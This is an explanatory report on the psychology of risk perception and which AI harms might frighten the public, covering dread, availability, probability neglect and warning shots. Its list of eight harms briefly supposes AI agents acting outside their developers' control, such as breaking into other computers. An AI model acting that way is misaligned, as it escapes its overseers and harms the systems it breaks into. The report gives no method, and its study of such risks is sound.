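# Dread, vividness and public fear in responses to AI incidents

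## What does it mean to ask which AI harm would frighten the public?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and why their judgements so often differ from the statistics. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the newer hazards it covers. People already lose money, jobs and occasionally relatives in events where an AI system played some part, and many researchers warn of far larger harms to come. Which of these harms would frighten the public is partly a psychological question, but also a political one, because many people credit public fear with some of the largest changes that governments have made.

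The size of a harm is a poor guide to the size of the response. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The Senate unanimously passed a safety bill, and according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the House later passed a different one by 396 votes to 10. The federal road-safety agency estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is about 67 deaths every sixteen hours, but no single day's deaths led to a bill.

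Some of this gap is sensible. Crash investigators could point to a receiver that picks up the position of nearby aircraft and say that it could have prevented the collision. Road deaths have many causes, and a permanent agency is already working on them. Psychologists explain much of the rest of the gap by how much dread a hazard arouses and how unfamiliar it is.

The crash seems to have moved Congress more than the public. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,112 adults about a week afterwards. In AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), roughly six in ten called flying safe, about the same share as for driving or walking. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) gives the exact figure for flying as 64%, down from 71% a year earlier. The earlier poll followed a run of manufacturing problems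 at Boeing, so respondents may already have been uneasy. Confidence in the federal agencies that oversee air safety fell from 62% to 55%, but the entire drop came from Democrats, whose party had just lost the White House. These results do not suggest that the public was frightened. A dramatic event, a strong reaction in the legislature and widespread fear can each occur without the others.

### The basic terms

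In this report, an AI incident is a publicly known event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term to actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly damage someone's health, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach human rights or certain legal obligations, or harm property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls events that could have led to such harm "AI hazards". This distinction suits an agency that wants to count injuries, but it is less useful for studying public fear, because people can be alarmed by a widely reported near miss but not by an injury they never hear about.

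A warning shot is an event that does limited harm but makes people take a larger danger seriously. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events from other technologies, lists half a dozen overlapping terms, and the definition of "warning shot" it quotes requires the event itself to be a global catastrophe. The looser definition above is more useful because it includes cases like the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. AI Impacts rates the harm there as too small to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. (Utilities had already cancelled many planned plants before the accident, so it reinforced an existing trend.) A related term is "fire alarm", an event after which everybody knows that everybody else also thinks it is time to act. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment of acting first,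 even if it teaches people nothing new about the danger.

Whether an event was a warning shot depends on how people interpreted it, so the label is hard to apply in advance. By definition, the worst did not happen, so observers can disagree about whether disaster came close or the safeguards held, and the facts of the event may not settle the question.

Everyday speech uses the words fear, concern and salience almost interchangeably. Fear is a state of alarm that people feel in the body and that pushes them to flee, avoid or do something. Concern is the share of people who say they are worried when surveyed about an issue. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or act on without being prompted. Most of what we know about public attitudes to AI comes from measurements of concern, which is a loose proxy for fear.

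High concern and low salience can easily coexist in one person. If a pollster asks a homeowner in a city on a fault line whether a major earthquake worries her, she says yes and means it. If the pollster asks what the biggest problem in her life is, she talks about her mortgage and her father's health. The first question supplied the topic, so she only had to agree that it was worrying. The second made her choose among everything on her mind, and other problems were more pressing.

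AI was in much the same position in the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, 1% gave an answer in the nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists government at 26% and the cost of living at 17%. High-salience issues in the November midterms included the economy, which about four in ten voters chose as the top issue, and the state of democracy, which about three in ten chose, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

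Quinnipiac and Gallup questioned different people, so differences between the samples could explain some of the contrast. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey that put both questions to the same 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 6% placed AI among their top two issues, and 25% did the first without the second. Only about 2% of voters therefore did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. The other 4% or so who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so most of the few voters who considered AI a leading issue apparently had reasons other than expecting extinction.

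The quarter is harder to interpret. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for The Argument, said that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. That is plausible, but the numbers also fit people who think extinction is a long way off, think nothing can be done about it, or ticked "likely" without believing it in a way that would guide their behaviour. Jain also warned against treating low salience as permanent. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls showed that the move would be unpopular but gave little indication of how sharply opinion would swing once it happened. This is a single comparison, and abortion was a familiar political fight long before 2022, but it is a reason to doubt that surveys taken before an event can predict the reaction after it.

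The last term is mobilisation, a rapid and lasting change in government institutions, laws or budgets in response to a perceived threat. The standard American examples are the build-up in science and space after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the new security apparatus after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hearings and stalled bills do not meet this definition.

### From event to mobilisation

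The popular account of how fear changes governments has seven steps: an event happens, people notice it, they link it to AI, they feel fear, the issue becomes salient, they demand action, and government reorganises. If each step after the first has an 80% chance of happening once the previous step has happened, the whole sequence finishes only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is invented, and it is probably too high for some steps.

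Many large harms get little attention. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their share of coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics. Heart disease gets little coverage partly because it kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so tomorrow's story would be the same as today's. AI harms that occur in a steady trickle could be overlooked for the same reason.

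The public may also fail to connect a harm to AI, or may blame the wrong technology. The AI Impacts catalogue includes two cases from Europe in the 1990s that had little to do with genetically modified crops. One was mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed, and the other was Dolly, the cloned sheep, who hurt nobody. AI Impacts lists both among the causes of a jump in opposition to those crops between 1996 and 1999, and of a de facto European moratorium that persists. AI Impacts says it checked some of its examples less carefully than others, and this causal claim is hard to verify. If it is even partly right, a frightening event can turn people against a technology that had nothing to do with it. People could turn against AI after an event it didn't cause, or blame another technology for harm that AI caused.

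People may also notice an event, understand its cause and stay fairly calm, as most Americans did about flying in February 2025. They may be uneasy about an issue but still worry more about the price of groceries. And they may approve of a policy without demanding it. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A legislator can conclude from that figure that it would be safe to vote for such a law, but not that anyone would vote against her for failing to act.

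Government itself can stall the response to a disaster. The Senate's aviation bill fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon, which had endorsed it in December, withdrew its support, citing budget burdens and security risks. The House then passed its own version, which the victims' families and leading senators from both parties criticised as too weak. Almost everyone in Congress had voted for at least one of the bills, but neither had become law. In late July, eighteen months after the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board was still asking lawmakers to reconcile the two texts (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

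The same episode departs from the chain in another way, because the limited pressure on officials came largely from bereaved families and an investigating agency with 50 recommendations. Officials can act because experts persuade them, because a small group keeps pressing them, or because they themselves fear something the public has barely heard of. A historical record of a frightening event and a large government response therefore does not establish that public fear linked the two.

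### Eight harms

Eight harms, running roughly from one victim to everybody, cover most of what people have in mind when they talk about danger from AI.

- A child dies, typically by suicide, after long conversations with a chatbot, and the family blames the company that made it.
- A fraudster uses software to copy a relative's voice and phones the victim with a plea for money.
- Someone makes a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act, and passes it around a school or workplace.
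- A worker loses a job because the employer has given the work to an AI system.
- Attackers use AI to break into the computers that run a water or power network and shut off supply.
- A person or group uses AI to help design or produce a pathogen, and a pandemic follows.
- AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, act outside their developers' control, for instance by breaking into other computers.
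- AI brings about the extinction of the human species.

A death linked to a chatbot, a cloned voice, a deepfake and a lost job are concrete harms, meaning present injuries to identifiable people. An engineered pandemic and extinction are catastrophic risks, meaning possible future harms to very many people. Attacks on infrastructure and agents that escape control could be either, depending on how much they disrupt and for how long.

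These harms would meet obstacles at different points in the chain. Someone who wires money to a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic. If hackers used AI to shut off a water supply, the dry taps would not show that AI was involved. The argument over a pandemic's origin can outlast the emergency. COVID-19 killed millions, and according to AI Impacts' summary, the possibility that it began in a Wuhan laboratory led to some efforts to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but to no significant change of policy.

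Job loss has nearly the opposite problem. People readily connect it with AI, perhaps too readily. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, though Axios adds that research suggests the real share is smaller. But people lose their jobs one at a time, so there may never be a single event that the whole country hears about at once.

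Human extinction would leave nobody to be frightened, so any public fear of it has to come from forecasts or from a smaller event that people take as a warning.

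## Why do some risks frighten people more than their death tolls suggest?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt to work out which dangers people will accept, using accident records rather than surveys. His paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that society had found acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident records would reflect what the public wants. Starr plotted the death rates of various activities against their monetary value. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than the involuntary risks it accepts, such as those from food preservatives. He also thought acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the danger for twice the benefit.

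Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results from his. The exponent was 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones, and the two lines crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between them. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its place along the axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about being able to control and avoid a danger. But they doubted that anyone could measure how much from accident records, because people act on risks as they perceive them and nobody had recorded those perceptions.

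### Thirty hazards and nine questions

Researchers using the psychometric paradigm instead ask people directly to rate many hazards on many qualities, then find the few dimensions that summarise the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study in 1978. Their 76 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and some of the members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

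Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise online in 2013 with 75 Americans and almost the same wording. One group ranked the 30 items by risk of death, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the rest against it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. Another group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The average ratings for three hazards show why death tolls alone predict reactions badly.

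| Quality (a 7 means the quality applies fully) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run the risk involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Harm comes later, not at once | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Those exposed do not know the risk | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Science does not know the risk | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
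| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| People feel gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| A mishap is likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Participants dreaded nuclear power far more than X-rays, although both expose people to radiation, so radiation alone cannot explain their fear. They also considered motor vehicles dangerous, scoring them 50 for risk, against 64 for nuclear power and 20 for X-rays, but they believed people could think fairly calmly about the danger of driving.

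### From nine qualities to two

Many of the nine qualities overlap. For example, people who take a risk voluntarily usually know about it and have some control over it. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such overlaps. An invented table of four hazards and four qualities illustrates the idea.

| Invented ratings, 1 to 7 | Kills many at once | Gut-level dread | Harm delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
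|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Food additive | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Lawnmower | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Buried toxic waste | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The two left-hand columns of ratings rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), and so do the two right-hand columns. Columns from different pairs are almost unrelated, with correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. The four columns therefore hold little more information than two would. Averaging each pair gives the dam 6.5 for dread and 1.5 for being unknown, and the food additive the reverse. The lawnmower scores 1.5 on both and the toxic waste 6.5 on both, so each hazard falls in a different corner of a map of the two averages.

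In a real study, the analyst uses the ratings to find which columns belong together, rather than deciding beforehand. The usual procedure finds the weighted combination of ratings that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the invented table, two combinations account for 98% of the variation. With the real ratings, two accounted for 80% in 1978 and 84% in 2013. The researchers name the combinations themselves, because the calculation produces only weights.

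One dimension, dread risk, combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, lack of control, gut-level fear and, in some studies, an unfair split between those who bear the danger and those who benefit. The other, unknown risk, reflects how new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood a danger is. "Perception of Risk" (Slovic, 1987) used this division, but the qualities divided less clearly in the first data, from 1978. There, lack of control grouped with the qualities of unknown risk, and gut-level dread was tied about equally to both dimensions. In 2013 both qualities fell clearly under dread risk, while involuntariness was split evenly between the two dimensions.

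Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in the 1970s. In *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article from the same research group, it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 items on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it. Cars are low on unknown risk and middling on dread. X-rays are low on dread and fairly high on unknown risk, because any harm comes years later and patients know little about it.

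### Dread and the wish for regulation

In *Rating the Risks*, experts' scores for the same 30 items followed estimated annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. Laypeople's scores followed the death estimates only moderately. Among the League members and a group of students, a combination of dread, lethality and their own guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted risk scores almost perfectly. Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, but members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth.

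Dread was also the best predictor of what people wanted done about a hazard. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. In data from 95 laypeople, perceived risk and the desire to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81 across the 30 hazards.

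Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it. The correlations fell from 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of the 1978 study to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, but participants on average considered the current level of risk about right. Commercial aviation ranked second on dread, but participants on average thought a somewhat higher risk would be acceptable.

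This is a small study, and some of its answers are doubtful. One group wanted skiing made about twelve times safer, although it had rated skiing much less risky than driving. Participants earned $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes on average, and the question about acceptable risk was the one that people in a pilot had found tiring. Still, the failure matters here because the link between fear and demands on government is one of the weaker ones between an incident and a mobilisation. Regulators have also made flying much safer since 1978, and people may dread a hazard without wanting more done if they believe somebody is already dealing with it.

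### Accidents as signals

Ratings of whole technologies do not explain why one accident changes an industry and another of the same size changes nothing. Some analysts proposed measuring the social impact of an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power above one, so that a single large disaster counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. With an exponent of 1.5, the 67 deaths in the Washington air collision would count as much as about 548 separate deaths. But Slovic and colleagues pointed to Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. Any such formula would score that accident at zero, so none could have predicted its effect on the nuclear industry.

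Researchers have suggested that accidents also carry information. An accident's signal value is the extent to which people read it as a warning of worse to come, regardless of the damage it did. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but when a badly designed steering system causes a car crash, they learn something about every car of that model.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents that varied in the number of deaths and in how much they revealed about the risk of similar accidents. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering participants attributed to an accident. It did not predict how worried they would be, how widely they thought the news should spread or how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat. Those answers depended on whether the accident suggested a breakdown in safety controls that could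 happen again elsewhere.

In a follow-up, 78 students considered an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities and rated its "signal value", meaning how far it would serve as a warning to society. Signal value correlated with both dread risk (0.58) and unknown risk (0.71), which together accounted for roughly 85% of its variation. It also had a correlation of 0.94 with the students' ratings of how serious the accident was. The accidents were hypothetical and the groups small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the pattern fits the Three Mile Island accident, which raised doubts about whether anyone understood the technology well enough to control it.

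The map of dread and unknown risk is less useful for predicting where alarm will spread. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Johnson and Tversky, who asked people which dangers seemed similar. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the standard qualities were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky thought such resemblances could guide reactions to new events. For instance, after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people grew wary of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods, which are just as easy to tamper with. If mad cow disease did help turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, a sense that both involved unnatural food may have mattered more than any similarity in their measured risks.

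### How well the two dimensions hold up

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) is by far the largest test of the paradigm. It covers 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine classic qualities. The researchers fitted a model to nine tenths of the items, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different splits. The nine qualities predicted 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk.

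The division into two dimensions had weaker support. One dimension, made up largely of the dread qualities, had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk and dominated the results. The second explained only slightly more of the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the classic unknown risk dimension. Ratings of how new or unknown a hazard was correlated with the dread dimension at least as strongly as with the second. Oddly, in Fox-Glassman and Weber's earlier data, people saw more unknown hazards as less risky once dread was taken into account, perhaps because several of the highest risk scores went to familiar hazards such as handguns and smoking. Dread thus has much firmer support than unknown risk as a guide to which technologies frighten people. Unfamiliarity may matter mainly after an accident, when people have to decide what it means.

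Hussain and colleagues also made predictions from free associations, the words people come up with when given a cue word. Combining these with the nine qualities raised the predicted share to 91.0%. Part of the improvement came from the emotional tone of the words and part from how common they were. Researchers who choose their questions in advance, as with these nine, can therefore miss some of what makes a danger feel large.

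The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made the more basic objection that the model accounts for only around 20% of the variation in individual answers (*Factors in Risk Perception*, 2000). He had earlier called its apparent success a "statistical illusion" created by analysing averages, in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) adds that repeating a result many times proves little if everybody uses the same misleading method.

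Averaging people's risk scores can greatly increase the share of variation that dread explains. Suppose a hazard's dread accounts for 20% of the variation in individual scores, and the other 80% is noise that differs from person to person. Averaging over 76 people divides the noise by 76, reducing it from 80 points to about 1, while dread's 20 points remain. Dread now accounts for 20 out of 21 points, or 95%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Hussain and colleagues averaged about 150 risk scores for each item, which left hardly any noise, so their result cannot answer Sjöberg's criticism.

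Defenders reply that the critics changed two things at once. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) accept in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* that averaging people's answers inflates the relationships. But they point out that most studies of individual answers had also switched from asking why people fear one hazard more than another to asking why one person fears a hazard more than someone else does. Dread could predict differences between hazards well but differences between people badly. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concluded that the classic dimensions explain individuals' answers better than people had thought.

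Slovic and colleagues had made a similar comparison much earlier, using individuals' ratings of the same hazard. People who dreaded a hazard more than others also tended to think it riskier, but the correlation reached 0.2 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. They called this "modest support" for their theory. They also gave a reason to expect low correlations. If everybody dreads nuclear power about equally, differences in dread cannot explain differences in opinion about it. When another team deliberately recruited people who disagreed about nuclear power, from Sierra Club environmentalists to nuclear engineers, many of the familiar relationships appeared across 367 individuals.

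Averages are reasonable to study for predicting which of several AI harms would alarm a whole country. They are much less useful for predicting who will be alarmed enough to act. The families who kept the aviation bill alive, for example, were a very small group. Sjöberg's other criticism, that the standard list omits important qualities, applies to both kinds of prediction. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) names "Tampering with Nature" as an important factor in whether people accept a technology. According to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, the sense that a hazard is unnatural accounts for most opposition to nuclear waste sites.

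### Is dread a mistake?

Whether governments ought to act on dread is a separate question. Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that public alarm pushes agencies into spending heavily on tiny risks. He wanted a small group of expert civil servants to set priorities instead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours cost-benefit analysis as a check on public fear, partly because frightened people give little weight to how unlikely an outcome is. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society pays too much for health gains that are smaller than it could achieve.

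The moral case for this view is strong. If a sum of money could save either two lives from a dreaded hazard or twenty on the roads, spending it on the dreaded hazard would save eighteen fewer lives. Lichtenstein, one of the founders of the psychometric paradigm, wrote with colleagues in 1988 that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible.

Those who see dread as an error can also point to beliefs that look badly wrong. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the official American assessment of the time, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. (The comparison is imperfect, since the official figure left out cancers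 that would appear later.)

Slovic and his colleagues reply that ignorance of death tolls explains less than it seems to. Laypeople give answers somewhat like the technical estimates when asked to estimate annual deaths. They give different answers when asked about risk because they also consider other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and threats to future generations. Scientists have no special authority over how much those things should matter. When Fischhoff and two other researchers built an index of risk for energy technologies, the ranking changed with the weights they gave to deaths, illness, dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic and his colleagues conclude that choosing a definition of risk is "a political act".

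Taking each ingredient of dread separately makes the dispute easier to judge. If a man fears a reactor because he thinks an accident would kill 100,000 people, engineers can check that belief and should tell him if it is wrong. A woman who objects that her town bears the danger while another town gets the electricity may have all her facts right. Reacting to signal value can also be sensible, since an accident that exposes a flaw in every reactor of one design is evidence about the rest. Gut feeling is the hardest ingredient to defend as a reason for policy, unless it comes from one of the others or the distress itself counts as a harm.

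Rating studies cannot show how much of people's dread belongs to each category. A better test would give people accurate figures and measure how much dread remained. The remaining dread might still not justify public spending. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, describes a clash between economics and ordinary moral feeling, and thinks the moral feeling needs a theory to support it.

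Deferring to experts works best when they can count the deaths, as they can for cars or handguns. For nuclear power in the 1970s, they had to rely on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. Forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI rest on evidence that is at least as weak, so there is no settled death toll by which to judge whether the public is too afraid or not afraid enough.

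## How do vivid events create fear, and how does it spread and fade?

Ratings of dread measure how people feel about a hazard at one moment, but an incident can change those feelings within days, and the change may not last. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as vivid memories fade. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for the rise in fear, some with much better evidence than others. Explaining how fear spreads from the scene of an event to a whole country, and why it later fades, also requires some sociology and political science.

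### Judging by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, explored it in ten small studies. In the best-known one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people think of words that start with K more easily than words with K in third place, such as "make".

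The choice of letters weakens this result. Only eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first, and the study used five of them. Someone who assumed, without trying to recall any words, that consonants are usually more common in first place than in third would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the study.

Another of the studies avoids the problem. Participants heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some wrote down the names they could remember, recalling an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 participants judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

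Availability is usually a decent guide to frequency, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads when something else makes examples memorable, such as fame or heavy news coverage. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for such errors in beliefs about causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans.

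| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students who were right | League members who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.9 | 20% | 23% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

The researchers also went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide nationally, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Two other groups of people estimated yearly deaths directly, and they tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the paper covered heavily. The correlation between coverage and overestimation was a little under 0.6 in both groups.

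This does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find gripping. Uncertainty could also explain some of the errors. Participants generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as people would if they were unsure and guessed towards the middle. Their estimates also depended on the figure they were given first. People who were told that 50,000 Americans die on the roads each year gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than people who were told that 1,000 die by electrocution. But the mistakes about particular causes were much the same across groups, and explaining the likely sources of error to people did not help them correct their estimates.

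### Judging by feeling

People also judge a danger by how they feel about its source. Psychologists call a feeling that something is good or bad "affect". People use the affect heuristic when they rely on that overall feeling to answer more specific questions about risks and benefits.

The idea explains why people tend to rate riskier activities as less useful. Societies tend to ban activities that are very risky and of little use, so among those that remain, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reasoned that if feeling produces the opposite pattern in people's ratings, that pattern should be stronger when people have no time to think. They had 54 students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. About half the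 students had 5.2 seconds for each rating. Across students, the correlation between an item's perceived risk and its perceived benefit averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it.

In their other experiment, students in Oregon read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. A paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though it described no benefits.

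Many people did not react this way. The paragraphs moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. Later, larger experiments reproduced the main pattern, except that reading about a technology's low benefits did not make people think it was riskier.

If the heuristic applies to AI, a frightening incident could make people see the technology as less useful as well as less safe. The heuristic could also protect AI companies, because someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day may rate its dangers as low for that reason alone.

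### Neglecting the odds

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their reasoned assessment of it. Physical reactions seem to depend little on probability. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had about the same heart rate whether the chance of receiving it was 50% or 100%.

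Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, looked for the same insensitivity in decisions. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. Some were told the outcome was a $20 penalty, and others a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. Sunstein gives the median payments for the penalty, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give those for the shock.

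| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. If avoiding a near-certain electric shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but the median participant in one experiment offered $7.

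Emotion may not fully explain why people neglect probability. *Valuing Money and Things* argues that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability, but have no number to multiply when the outcome is a shock. On that view, people would also be fairly insensitive to the odds of an outcome that was neither monetary nor frightening. People can also neglect small probabilities when they are calm. In a study by Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein describes, the average premium people would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

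In an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing money with pain, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. All the students considered cancer, but half also read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. These are the results from Harvard.

| Cancer risk removed | Plain description, mean (median) | Vivid description, mean (median) |
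|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

Students given the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, while those given the vivid one would pay nearly the same to remove either risk. The vivid wording hardly changed what students would pay to remove the larger risk, so the finding depends almost entirely on the students who considered the smaller one. The groups were very small, one with only 13 people. An earlier run at the University of Chicago produced the same four medians, which gives the finding some support, but it was also too small for firm conclusions.

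People who ignore probability can become complacent as easily as they can panic. Sunstein describes risks as either "off-screen", where people treat them as zero, or "on-screen", where people will pay far more than the expected loss to eliminate them. In one survey, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Ignoring such a small risk can be a sensible way for one person to save attention, but a government has to consider the total risk across everyone's trips. If 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, about 400 of them will die. An incident can move a risk from off-screen to on-screen without making it any more likely.

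Calling it an error to focus on the worst case assumes that somebody knows the odds. Sunstein allows that this focus might be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. Forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI come close to that situation.

### One victim and many

Many psychologists have thought that one identified person moves people more than many anonymous ones do, which they call the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared donations to one hungry girl in Mali with donations to millions of hungry people described only in statistics. The girl received about twice as much. Teaching people about this inconsistency before they donated reduced their gifts to the girl and did not increase their gifts to the statistical victims.

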